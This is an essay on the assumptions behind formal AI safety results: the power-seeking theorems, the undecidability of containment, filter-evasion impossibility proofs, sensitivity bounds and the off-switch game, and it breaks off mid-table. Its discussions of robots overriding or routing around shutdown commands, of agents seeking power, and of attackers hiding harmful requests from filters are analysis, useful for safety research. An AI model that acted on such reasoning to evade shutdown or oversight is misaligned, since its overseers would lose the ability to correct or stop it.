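The theorem applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable setting θ, such as a reward function or utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks something in A. A setting favours A if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), and favours B if the reverse holds. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such permutations, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then each setting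 that favours A corresponds to n settings that favour B. So in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

In the small example, A contains shutdown and B contains the other three final states. The reward on shutdown can be swapped with the reward on any of those three, so n is 3 and at least three-quarters of the settings that favour either side favour continuing. This answered Turner and colleagues' question about whether more symmetry would strengthen the tendency. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli raise the bound for one of the original paper's own toy environments from a half to three-quarters.

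The proof doesn't assume that the agent acts optimally. It covers an agent that chooses at random, and one that tries actions, estimates their rewards from experience and then sticks with the best. It also doesn't require the agent to observe everything in its environment. A critic who rejected the 2021 theorem only because real agents are imperfect can't reject this proof for the same reason.

Critics can still object that retargetability is an assumption, and that not every procedure satisfies it. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure that always picks A whatever its setting. A system built to obey every stop command regardless of its other goals would also lack retargetability with respect to shutdown, if anyone could build it reliably.

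The word "most" again needs care. In another example, a setting from 1 to 6 determines the choice, with 1 leading to A and the rest to B. Five of the six settings lead to B, but an engineer who leaves the setting at 1 gets A every time.

Results can also depend on what one permutes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions, and suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the player chooses by rewards attached to actions, most settings of those rewards lead it to choose one of the other four actions and die. If it chooses by rewards attached to final outcomes, most settings lead it to climb down, because a living player can reach more outcomes. Both counts are correct, so predicting what a real agent will do requires knowing which kind of reward describes it, and that can't be learned from the theorem.

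Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, and so may eventually produce agents that seek power over humans. They present this as speculation, so an accurate report of their work would distinguish it from the theorem.

### Turner's reservations and the continuing defence

Turner himself came to doubt the framing of the first paper. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that try to get reward. Rewards alter a network during training by reinforcing whatever computations led to them, and the trained network may pursue something other than reward, or nothing in particular. If so, a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may not describe any system that people train.

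He has since written that the 2021 paper mistakenly treats reward as the agent's goal, that the 2022 paper does so to a lesser degree, and that he was very wrong to disagree with a colleague who had called thinking about optimal policies misguided. He added disclaimers to the earlier paper. He is objecting to the assumption that the reward function describes what the trained agent wants, and he has not withdrawn any theorem. He still thinks the results are informative about agents that plan with their own internal goals, where one would permute those goals instead of the rewards.

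Tarsney offers the most careful recent defence, though a partial one. He replaces Markov decision processes with finite decision trees and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes, so his results need fewer assumptions about goals and environments. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, favouring no outcome in advance and ruling out no utility function. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal for agents whose utility functions are drawn this way.

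Tarsney also proves a limit on how well that predicts an agent's behavior. In many situations, no convergent notion of power can rank all of the agent's options, so we cannot predict its choice without knowing more about its goals. Predictions are better for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. He leaves open whether all this poses a catastrophic risk, partly because he finds it unclear how hard it will be to train power-seeking tendencies out of an AI system.

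Other defenders make a bolder claim that relies little on the theorems. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for a proof. One participant in an online discussion replied that power-seeking explains a great deal about markets, biology and computer security. The participant added that an AI system that never converged on it would be too weak for the most ambitious uses, and that someone else could build a stronger system that did. Another participant answered that a programming agent might understand the argument for taking over the world perfectly well and still keep writing code, because its training had shaped it to do so.

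The disagreement is about which kinds of agents emerge from training and which kinds win in competition. None of the theorems compares the strength of agents that seek power with that of agents that don't, so even a perfect proof of the claim about "most reward functions" would not settle it. Defenders could be right, but they would need a different kind of evidence to show it.

### Every program and this program

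Impossibility theorems are easily overstated in a different way. A limit on methods that must work for every program is reported as a limit on what anyone can know about one particular program.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program eventually halts. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to AI. Suppose that someone had a procedure that correctly decides, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things:

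1. It runs T on I in a simulation, where T can do no damage.
2. If T halts, it does something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when T halts on I. The harm-detecting procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible, so no such procedure can exist.

Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes the point. It applies to any property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. If "safe" is a property of this kind, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it is safe.

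The proofs are valid, but their conclusion is about all programs at once. For any single program and input, the answer is yes or no, so either "always print yes" or "always print no" is a procedure that gives the correct answer. Undecidability arises only when one procedure has to be right about infinitely many cases. Anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints "hello" can verify that it is harmless.

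Even so, people may be unable to settle some individual cases. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and does harm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove it harmless from those axioms alone. Engineers do not need to build that program, however. They can write systems with a safety proof in mind and refuse to run any system that lacks one.

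A checker that works in this way labels each program "proved safe" or "not proved". It never approves a harmful program if its definition of harm is right, but it rejects some harmless ones. Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. Programmers rely on this compromise every day, since type checkers reject some programs that would have run without trouble. The Lean proofs of 89 published algorithms, described in the previous section, are likewise proofs about particular programs.

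The reply is weaker for AI agents that write and run code. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would contain every program that a universal computer can run, and would take inputs as complex as the state of the world. If a system will run any code it receives, determining what it will do on an arbitrary input raises the halting problem again. But designers can limit how long the code runs. If the limit is a million steps, anyone can find out whether a piece of code finishes in time by running it for that many steps. The theorem gives designers a reason to impose such limits, but it does not show that containment is impossible.

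One can also object that Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so a procedure could in principle examine every state they might enter, but there are far too many states to do this in practice. Verifying a large neural network may well be infeasible in practice too, but the reasons would be the network's size and the difficulty of defining harm, rather than Turing's theorem.

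### Impossibility results since 2021

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2023), sorts theorems relevant to AI by how they work: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The undecidability results fall under deduction, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone does not reveal an agent's goals falls under indistinguishability. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply. They concluded that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security, which is a weaker claim than "AI cannot be made safe" but still needs a qualification. The results rule out a perfect method for arbitrary systems, though a proof about one chosen system can be as certain as its assumptions.

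*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for every AI model, whether it is aligned. The paper does not conclude that alignment is hopeless. It shows that a set of provably aligned systems can be built from a finite stock of provably aligned operations, and it recommends designs that are certain to halt. It also recommends building alignment into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards. This may be good advice, but it does not follow from undecidability, because a developer tests a particular model and the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every model. The construction also requires a property that is preserved when operations are combined. Reading a private file and sending an email can each be harmless, but doing one after the other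 may not be.

Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The argument behind such results is roughly as follows. A program asks the AI system whether the program itself will halt, then does the opposite of whatever the system answers. If the system declines to answer, the program halts. A safe system must decline, since either answer would be false. A person who trusts the system to be safe can work this out and conclude that the program halts, so the person solves a problem that the system cannot.

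In Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, a "safe" system never makes a false claim, so even one in a trillion would make it unsafe. A system also fails to count as "generally intelligent" if a human does better on even one contrived question. The theorem is a reason to distrust anyone who promises all three properties in their strict forms. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical deployments may use looser definitions. If either definition allows rare errors, the theorem no longer applies, so it is no reason to stop trying to build capable systems that rarely say false things.

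Ball, Gluch and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that inspect prompts before they reach a language model. They prove, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no efficient filter works. An attacker can hide a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing time to solve and the filter does not. The filter can distinguish the disguised request from an innocent one hardly better than by guessing, so the result is harder to dismiss than one that only rules out exact compliance.

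Ball and colleagues conclude from this and related theorems about filtering outputs that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. That goes further than the theorem about prompts, which shows that some models defeat every efficient filter, but not whether a particular deployed model does. A developer could also give the filter as much computing time as the model, or train the model to refuse when it decodes a harmful request. The second remedy would support their broader view that a model needs judgement of its own. The theorem is a serious warning for a developer who plans to guard a powerful model with a filter that uses much less computing time. Such a developer would next need to find out whether the model can solve puzzles that the filter cannot.

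## Kinds of unrealistic assumption

Every model of a real system is inaccurate in some way. No checker has an error rate of exactly 0.01, but nobody would reject the theorem about the three checkers because the true figure was 0.0101. A critic who objects that a result's assumptions are unrealistic therefore has to say which assumption is false and why that matters for the conclusion. Economists have argued about how to do this since the 1950s.

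### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

Critics complained that economic theory treats people as selfish, lightning-fast calculators of pleasure and pain. The economist Milton Friedman (1953) replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that this is beside the point unless the critic has another theory that predicts better. He argued that no theory's assumptions are fully realistic, so we should ask whether they are good enough approximations for the purpose at hand, and find out by checking the theory's predictions. For example, he said, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he solves the equations of motion before each one, even though he doesn't.

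Someone defending a safety guarantee might use this defence and say that it does not matter whether the checkers' errors are independent, as long as the vote fails as rarely as the theorem predicts. Part of Friedman's argument does apply here. He assumes that the purpose of a theory is to predict, and a guarantee predicts that failures will be no more common than a stated rate.

He also assumes that someone can compare the prediction with what happens. This is feasible for common failures. If the committee reviewed about 10,000 separate bad actions and approved none, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.000298. A large email provider's spam filter receives that many bad messages quickly. But nobody has 10,000 real attempts by an AI system to seize control of a data centre, and nobody should try to collect them. Researchers most want proofs for cases like this, where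 they cannot test the prediction directly.

Friedman's argument also works only if future cases resemble those already observed. The billiard player will face the same kind of table tomorrow. But a safety guarantee may have to cover a new model that can do things its predecessors could not, or attackers who look for the circumstances in which an assumption fails.

Finally, the theorist must be able to recover from a wrong prediction. An economist who is wrong about next year's prices can revise the theory and try again. But if a guarantee is meant to rule out an irreversible failure, the first observation to contradict it would come too late to be useful.

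In Friedman's view, successful predictions give us reason to accept a theory, and its assumptions need no separate support. With a guarantee, by contrast, the assumptions are supposed to give us reason to accept the prediction. If nobody can test the prediction, the main question left is whether the assumptions are true.

This suggests the reverse of Friedman's advice. Even when we cannot test a guarantee's conclusion, we can often test its assumptions. Hossain and colleagues needed only 400 ordinary comparisons to show that three leading models make many of the same mistakes. That is a reason to doubt a guarantee about rare disasters if it assumes that such models err independently. Friedman was still right that whether an approximation is good enough depends on the purpose.

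### Negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, traced Friedman's position to a failure to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on whatever the theory is about. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption makes developing the theory simpler, usually as a first step that the theorist plans to improve on.

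Some work on verifying neural networks assumes exact arithmetic, which is a negligibility assumption. Certain programs, called verifiers, prove that a network will classify an image correctly even if someone alters every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Some verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, although computers round numbers at every step. The rounding errors are tiny, but Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images where they would change the result. They found altered images that a network misclassified, even though a verifier had certified the network against alterations of that size. A factor that is negligible for nearly all inputs can still matter when an attacker chooses the input.

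A limit on running time is a domain assumption that avoids Turing's theorem about halting. A guarantee for code that stops within a million steps doesn't cover code that runs longer. Designers can make this assumption true by installing a timer that stops the code, which is often easier than extending the proof.

Calling an assumption a first step doesn't show that the next step will succeed. The original theorem about FairBot makes the heuristic assumption that the program can search through proofs of unlimited length. Critch later replaced this with a limit on proof length but relied on a proof with a gap, so the step from the simple case to the realistic one needed as much checking as any other proof.

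Each kind of assumption requires different evidence. Someone who treats a factor as negligible must provide a measurement or calculation of its effect. Someone who limits the domain must show that the system falls inside it, and someone who makes a heuristic assumption must produce the improved result before anyone relies on the original one. Friedman held that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions. This claim is least plausible for domain assumptions, since a theory whose domain contains no real system applies to nothing.

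### How an assumption changes its role

The same words can express any of these assumptions, and their role can change as one author cites another. Suppose a researcher proves the checker theorem by assuming that errors are independent, and leaves correlated errors for future work. Independence is then a heuristic assumption. A survey accurately reports that the vote reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% for committees with independent errors. Independence now limits the domain. A company then cites the survey and announces, without mentioning independence, that its committee of three AI models lets through about 0.03% of bad actions. This claim is reasonable only if any dependence between the company's models is negligible, which nobody has argued or checked by measuring it.

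The company overstated the survey's result by dropping a condition. If it restores the condition, the claim becomes accurate but rests on an assumption that is probably false of the company's models. Something similar seems to have happened in cryptography, judging by Goldreich's complaint about how people read proofs in the random oracle model.

Only some false assumptions are worth this attention. The economist Dani Rodrik, in *Economics Rules* (2015), calls an assumption critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would substantially change the conclusion. In a competitive market, capping a product's price below the going price reduces the amount that firms sell. A monopolist faced with a moderate cap may sell more, because it no longer gains by holding back supply to keep the price up. Competition is therefore a critical assumption in an argument about price caps, but not in an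 argument that a tax on cigarettes will raise their price, since the tax normally does so in both kinds of market.

We can apply Rodrik's test to the three checkers. If their error rates are 0.008, 0.01 and 0.012 instead of all being 0.01, the vote's error rate is 0.000294 instead of 0.000298, so the assumption of equal rates is not critical. The assumption of independence is critical, because the vote's error rate rose to 0.0028 in the earlier example where all the errors fell on the most difficult tenth of bad actions. But a weaker claim, that the vote does better than a single checker, would still hold in that example, because 0.0028 is well below 0.01. Whether an assumption is critical depends on the conclusion, so a critic has to say which conclusion they are disputing.

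*Chameleons* (2014), by Paul Pfleiderer, a professor of finance at Stanford, describes a way of evading such criticism. A chameleon is a model whose assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply there anyway. When someone questions the assumptions, the model's defenders reply that it is only a theoretical exercise, that all models are unrealistic, or that Friedman showed that assumptions do not matter. When the questioning stops, they go back to using the model to give practical advice. One of Pfleiderer's examples is a model that purports to show that banks should borrow heavily, but assumes that they can arrange their assets to avoid the risk of default.

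Pfleiderer objects to applying such models to policy without first checking their assumptions against what we already know about the world, though he does not object to them as theory. He thinks the fact that nobody has yet tested a model's predictions is a poor excuse for skipping this check.

Both optimists and pessimists can use formal results about AI safety in the same way. A company might advertise the 0.03% figure but, when a customer asks about correlated errors, answer that the calculation was only an illustration. Someone else might cite the power-seeking theorems as proof that advanced AI will try to overpower people but, when a critic asks about the shuffled rewards, answer that they are theorems about Markov decision processes. Turner and colleagues warned against the stronger reading, so the fault would lie with whoever cited them that way. A critic can ask the defender to choose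 between the stronger and weaker claims. If the company says its figure is only an illustration, for example, it should remove the figure from its advertisement.

### Favourable and conservative assumptions

A false assumption can be favourable or conservative. A favourable assumption makes the conclusion easier to reach than it would be in reality. A conservative assumption makes the conclusion harder to reach, so the result still holds in the easier real case.

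A conservative assumption does not undermine a guarantee. Let S be the set of attacks that a proof covers, and let R be the set of attacks that can really happen. The proof shows that no attack in S succeeds with probability greater than some number ε. If R lies entirely inside S, then no real attack succeeds with probability greater than ε, even if S also contains attacks that nobody could carry out. If R contains even one attack outside S, the proof does not limit that attack's probability of success, which could be 1.

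The one-time pad, an old encryption method, rests on assumptions of both kinds. The sender and receiver share a secret key k, a random string of bits as long as the message m, and the sender transmits c = m ⊕ k. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. For any ciphertext c and any message m of the same length, exactly one key turns m into c, namely m ⊕ c. All keys are equally likely, so every message had the same chance of producing the ciphertext the eavesdropper sees, and no amount of computing can reveal which one the sender chose. Real eavesdroppers have limited computing power, so the assumption that it is unlimited is false but conservative.

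The proof also assumes that the operators follow the rules, and in particular that they never use a key twice. This is favourable if real operators are careless or dishonest. Given two messages encrypted with the same key, an eavesdropper can compute

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

When two messages are encrypted with the same key, combining the encrypted texts cancels out the key, and what remains is often enough to work out both messages. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of key for its one-time pads, and American codebreakers later read about 3,000 Soviet messages in whole or in part. Shannon's proof remained correct, but its very cautious assumption about computing power did not make up for its false assumption that operators would use each key only once.

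In guarantees about AI, the assumption that the operator is honest is favourable for the same reason. It removes from S everything a dishonest operator might do, such as switching off a checker or approving an action that all the checkers rejected. The assumption that the checkers are honest is also favourable when one of them may be adversarial.

Whether an assumption is favourable or conservative depends on whom it helps and on the conclusion. In a safety guarantee, unlimited computing power is a conservative assumption about the attacker but a favourable one about the defender, as in the original FairBot theorem. The reverse is true for an impossibility theorem. Ball and colleagues proved that some language models defeat every filter that has much less computing time than the model. If they had allowed the filter more time than any developer could provide, the assumption would have been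 conservative, because the theorem would also have ruled out weaker filters. The theorem they proved does not apply when a developer gives the filter as much time as the model.

Whether an assumption is favourable or conservative also depends on the facts about the system. Assuming that the three checkers err independently is favourable if they tend to make the same mistakes, but conservative if they were trained to have different weaknesses and so err together less often than chance would predict. An author who calls an assumption conservative is therefore making a factual claim about the system, and needs evidence for it.

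Conservative assumptions can make a guarantee impractical or impossible. The one-time pad needs a secret key as long as the message. Public-key encryption cannot be secure against unlimited computing power, because an attacker could try every private key. Cryptographers therefore assume that attackers have limited time and that certain problems are too hard to solve in that time. If such a problem is easier than they think, they have made a favourable assumption without knowing it.

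### False but nearly true: the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

Computer scientists who study the speed of algorithms make assumptions of the same kind, and in October 2026 two of their most widely used ones turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm does this in about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could do it in about n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the corresponding hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower that exponent by any fixed amount.

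Researchers used these hypotheses to argue that other problems are hard. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, explains a classic argument by Gajentaan and Overmars about moving a rod past obstacles. Three points (a, 0), (c, 1) and (b, 2), one on each of three horizontal lines, lie on one straight line exactly when a + b = 2c, so finding three such points is a form of 3SUM. If each horizontal line is a wall with a small hole at every given point, a long rod can slide through all three walls only if three holes line up. A fast method for deciding whether the rod can get through would therefore give a fast method for 3SUM. So if the 3SUM hypothesis is true, planning the rod's movement takes about n² steps in the worst case.

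*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that the AI model Claude had discovered. The algorithm calculates selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices in less time than writing out the whole product would take. The paper uses it to solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995. Claude also verified the main results in Lean.

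This did not expose any error in the argument about the rod. It is still true that if 3SUM takes about n² steps, so does planning the rod's movement. But the premise is false, and Fischer calls lower bounds that rest on a false premise "vacuous", while noting that the reductions behind them remain correct.

The conclusions of such arguments are now false in some cases and open in others. Some problems, such as finding the second-shortest route between two points of a directed network, are equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths, meaning that a faster algorithm for either gives a faster algorithm for the other. The claim that these problems take about n³ steps is now false, and the old proofs of hardness can be used to build faster algorithms. The new algorithm gives no improvement for problems that are only known to be at least as hard as 3SUM, such as finding three points on a common line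 among n points anywhere in the plane. Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that it is now open whether anyone can find such points in substantially fewer than n² steps.

Fischer repairs the claim about the rod by replacing its assumption, and leaves the proof almost unchanged. He shows that the argument also works with four or more walls, so it can start from the hypothesis that no fast algorithm finds four or more evenly spaced numbers in a given set.

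Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 divides the number of steps by n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that is a reduction of less than 2%. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be about 2^1250, a number with 377 digits. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous, so the textbook algorithm remains the practical choice. An engineer who relied on the 3SUM hypothesis to estimate how long a program would run was therefore unaffected by its being false. In Rodrik's terms, the difference between 2 and 1.9992 was critical only for a theorist who relied on the hypothesis to show that no algorithm could improve the exponent, because that argument failed entirely.

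An assumption can therefore be false but nearly true. It is harder to know that it is nearly true than that it is false, and the exponents soon changed again. Also in October, Majdoddin (2026), in *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172*, reached 1.9945 for 3SUM and 2.9945 for shortest paths. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM exponent corresponds to a saving of about 11%, again ignoring constant factors. That same month Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, reached 2.9964 for shortest paths with a simpler algorithm than the original. In November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, used a different method to obtain a faster 3SUM algorithm. Their method also refuted the analogous hypothesis for five numbers, seven numbers and every larger odd number, which the original method had not done.

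Each faster algorithm sets a minimum on how wrong the old hypothesis was, but not a maximum. The true exponent for 3SUM might be 1.99 or 1.5. Only a lower bound that rests on no unproved hypothesis could settle this, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes such bounds for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

The exponential time hypothesis, a related assumption that failed in the same month, was further from the truth. It states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of studies in computer science and biology rely on it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), which reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced disproofs on the same day. OpenAI's algorithm takes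 less than exponential time, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that a version of the proof has passed Lean. For large enough formulas, the ratio of the time the hypothesis required to the time the algorithm takes grows exponentially.

The result also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a stronger version that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed three weeks earlier among the conjectures their work did not affect. The drop of only 0.0008 in 3SUM's exponent was therefore a poor guide to how wrong other hardness assumptions could be. A designer who relies on an assumption that may be false needs an upper limit on how wrong it can be.

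## How far a conclusion survives a false assumption

Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, argued online about whether mathematics can supply limits of this kind. Shah gave the example of engineers who have never seen a bridge collapse from resonance, which happens when a force pushes on it in time with its natural swing. Their bridges aren't safe from resonance, so they shouldn't be able to prove that they are. They will either fail to prove it or prove it from a false assumption. Shah thinks that people who want proofs about a system in a complex environment often face the same choice.

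Kosoy replied that resonance appears in the simplest mathematical models of a swinging object, so the engineers could have found it on paper. They could also prove that the bridge is stable under every force within stated limits of size and frequency. That proof would cover resonance even if they had never heard of it, as long as real forces stay within those limits. She agreed that the assumptions behind applied mathematics are often false and that people just hope they are close enough. But when the stakes justify the effort, she said, one can work out how much a violation affects the result and use outside knowledge to check that the real violation is small enough.

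This answers Shah's objection for any assumption that has been written down and can be measured. It helps less with a force that nobody thought to include, which is why Shah asked Kosoy to imagine engineers who had not yet seen a collapse. Kosoy accepts that under time pressure the best available plan may be a mixture of unrealistic models, experiments and informal reasoning. She wrote a follow-up essay, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, and later remarked that none of the main participants in the wider debate seemed to have changed their views much.

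### A sensitivity bound for the three checkers

Kosoy is describing a sensitivity bound: a proved limit on how much worse the conclusion gets as an assumption is violated by a given amount. The three checkers have a simple one. The vote fails only if some pair errs together, and with independent errors each of the three pairs does so with probability 0.0001. If the true figure for each pair is at most 0.0001 + κ, where κ measures the departure from independence, then

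probability of failure ≤ 3(0.0001 + κ) = 0.0003 + 3κ

In the earlier example where all the errors fell on the most difficult tenth of bad actions, two checkers err together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. So κ is 0.0009 and the bound is 0.003, compared with the exact figure of 0.0028. To use this bound, a designer needs to measure how often pairs of checkers make the same mistake, but doesn't have to assume that errors are independent. As long as κ is below about 0.0032, the vote is guaranteed to err less often than a single checker.

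A sensitivity bound keeps the original assumption as the special case in which the violation is zero. Turner and Tadepalli instead replaced an unrealistic assumption, optimality, with retargetability and proved a new theorem.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and wants the best result for the person, but does not know what the action is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either permit it or switch the robot off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but cannot write down all her preferences in advance.

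The first theorem assumes that the person is rational, meaning that she permits the action if it is good for her and otherwise switches the robot off. Waiting for her decision is then never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because she will permit it only if it is good.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a rational person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks every bad action. Now suppose that she decides wrongly with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

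0.6(1 − p)(10) + 0.4p(−10) = 6 − 10p

Each percentage point added to the human's error rate, p, lowers the value of waiting by 0.1. Waiting is still the best choice while 6 − 10p is greater than 2, that is, while p is below 0.4. The assumption of perfect rationality is false of everyone, but the conclusion holds for anyone who decides correctly more than 60% of the time. When p is above 0.4, the robot does better by acting without permission. If p is 1, waiting is worth −4, since she blocks every good action and permits every bad one. Few people are wrong that consistently, but a faulty channel that swapped "yes" and "no", or an attacker who controlled the channel, would have the same effect.

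*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, such as a person being better at recognising good actions than bad ones. If she blocks good actions with probability p and permits bad ones with probability q, waiting is worth 6(1 − p) − 4q. If she permits everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and if she blocks everything, it is worth 0. Waiting is worth more than acting at once only if her decisions depend on whether the action is good.

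Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and proved that waiting is best exactly when

σ² × (average slope) > |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The slope is the rate at which the human's probability of permitting the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision that differs from what the robot would have done alone. The left-hand side is what the robot gains because corrections carry information, and the right-hand side is what it would expect to lose if they came at random. A robot that is already confident has a small σ², so it has less to gain from waiting. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is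 a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

In the example with payoffs of +10 and −10, let b be the robot's probability that the action is good and p the probability that the person judges it wrongly. Waiting is worth 10(b − p) and acting is worth 10(2b − 1), so waiting beats acting when p is less than 1 − b, and beats switching off when p is less than b. The robot therefore waits if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. If b is 0.6, it waits as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time, and if b is 0.99, less than 1% of the time. If b is 1, any error makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot certain of the action's value will wait only for a perfectly rational person.

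Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot very unsure of itself, so that it will defer even to someone who makes many mistakes, makes it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

### Carey's objection

So far the robot's probabilities have been correct, so when it overrides the person it does so, on average, for her benefit. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the purpose of an off switch is to stop a system when everything else has gone wrong, which includes the case in which the robot's beliefs are wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework to which the off-switch game belongs. The robot tries to maximise a person's reward while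 learning what that reward is.)

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. With probability 5%, the robot has the error and the risky action is disastrous, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value of the game. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives.

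Adding a shutdown command does not help. The faulty robot assigns zero value to being off and a positive value to both possible results of the risky action, so it ignores the command. A robot can learn from a shutdown command that it is mistaken only if it already assigned some probability to being mistaken in that way. Carey then supposes that the designers have programmed the robot to obey any shutdown command, whatever it believes. The person can now order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the command takes effect, it will take that route, and the expected value is negative again.

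None of this refutes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' proof, which assumes that the robot's initial beliefs match the true probabilities. They listed the effects of wrong models among the questions for future work. The example with payoffs of +10 and −10 gives some idea of how wrong the robot's beliefs can be before the conclusion fails. If the person errs 5% of the time, the robot waits for any b between 0.05 and 0.95, even though the true probability is 0.6. It can therefore be badly wrong about the action and still defer. But if b is above 0.95, so that the robot is almost certain the action is good, it will act without waiting, and the person will get 2 on average instead of 5.5.

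In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of evidence might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration". A robot that learns from plenty of data using a wrong model may become almost certain of the wrong answer, and the person then loses her influence over it when she most needs it.

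Carey concludes that designers should look for shutdown guarantees with weaker assumptions. For instance, a guarantee might require that one small, verified module works, rather than that all of the robot's prior beliefs are correct. This seems right for a system that nobody has tested thoroughly, since the off switch is there partly to protect against errors in those beliefs.

### Other assumptions of the off-switch game

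Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything that the AI system knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the AI system knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

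| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
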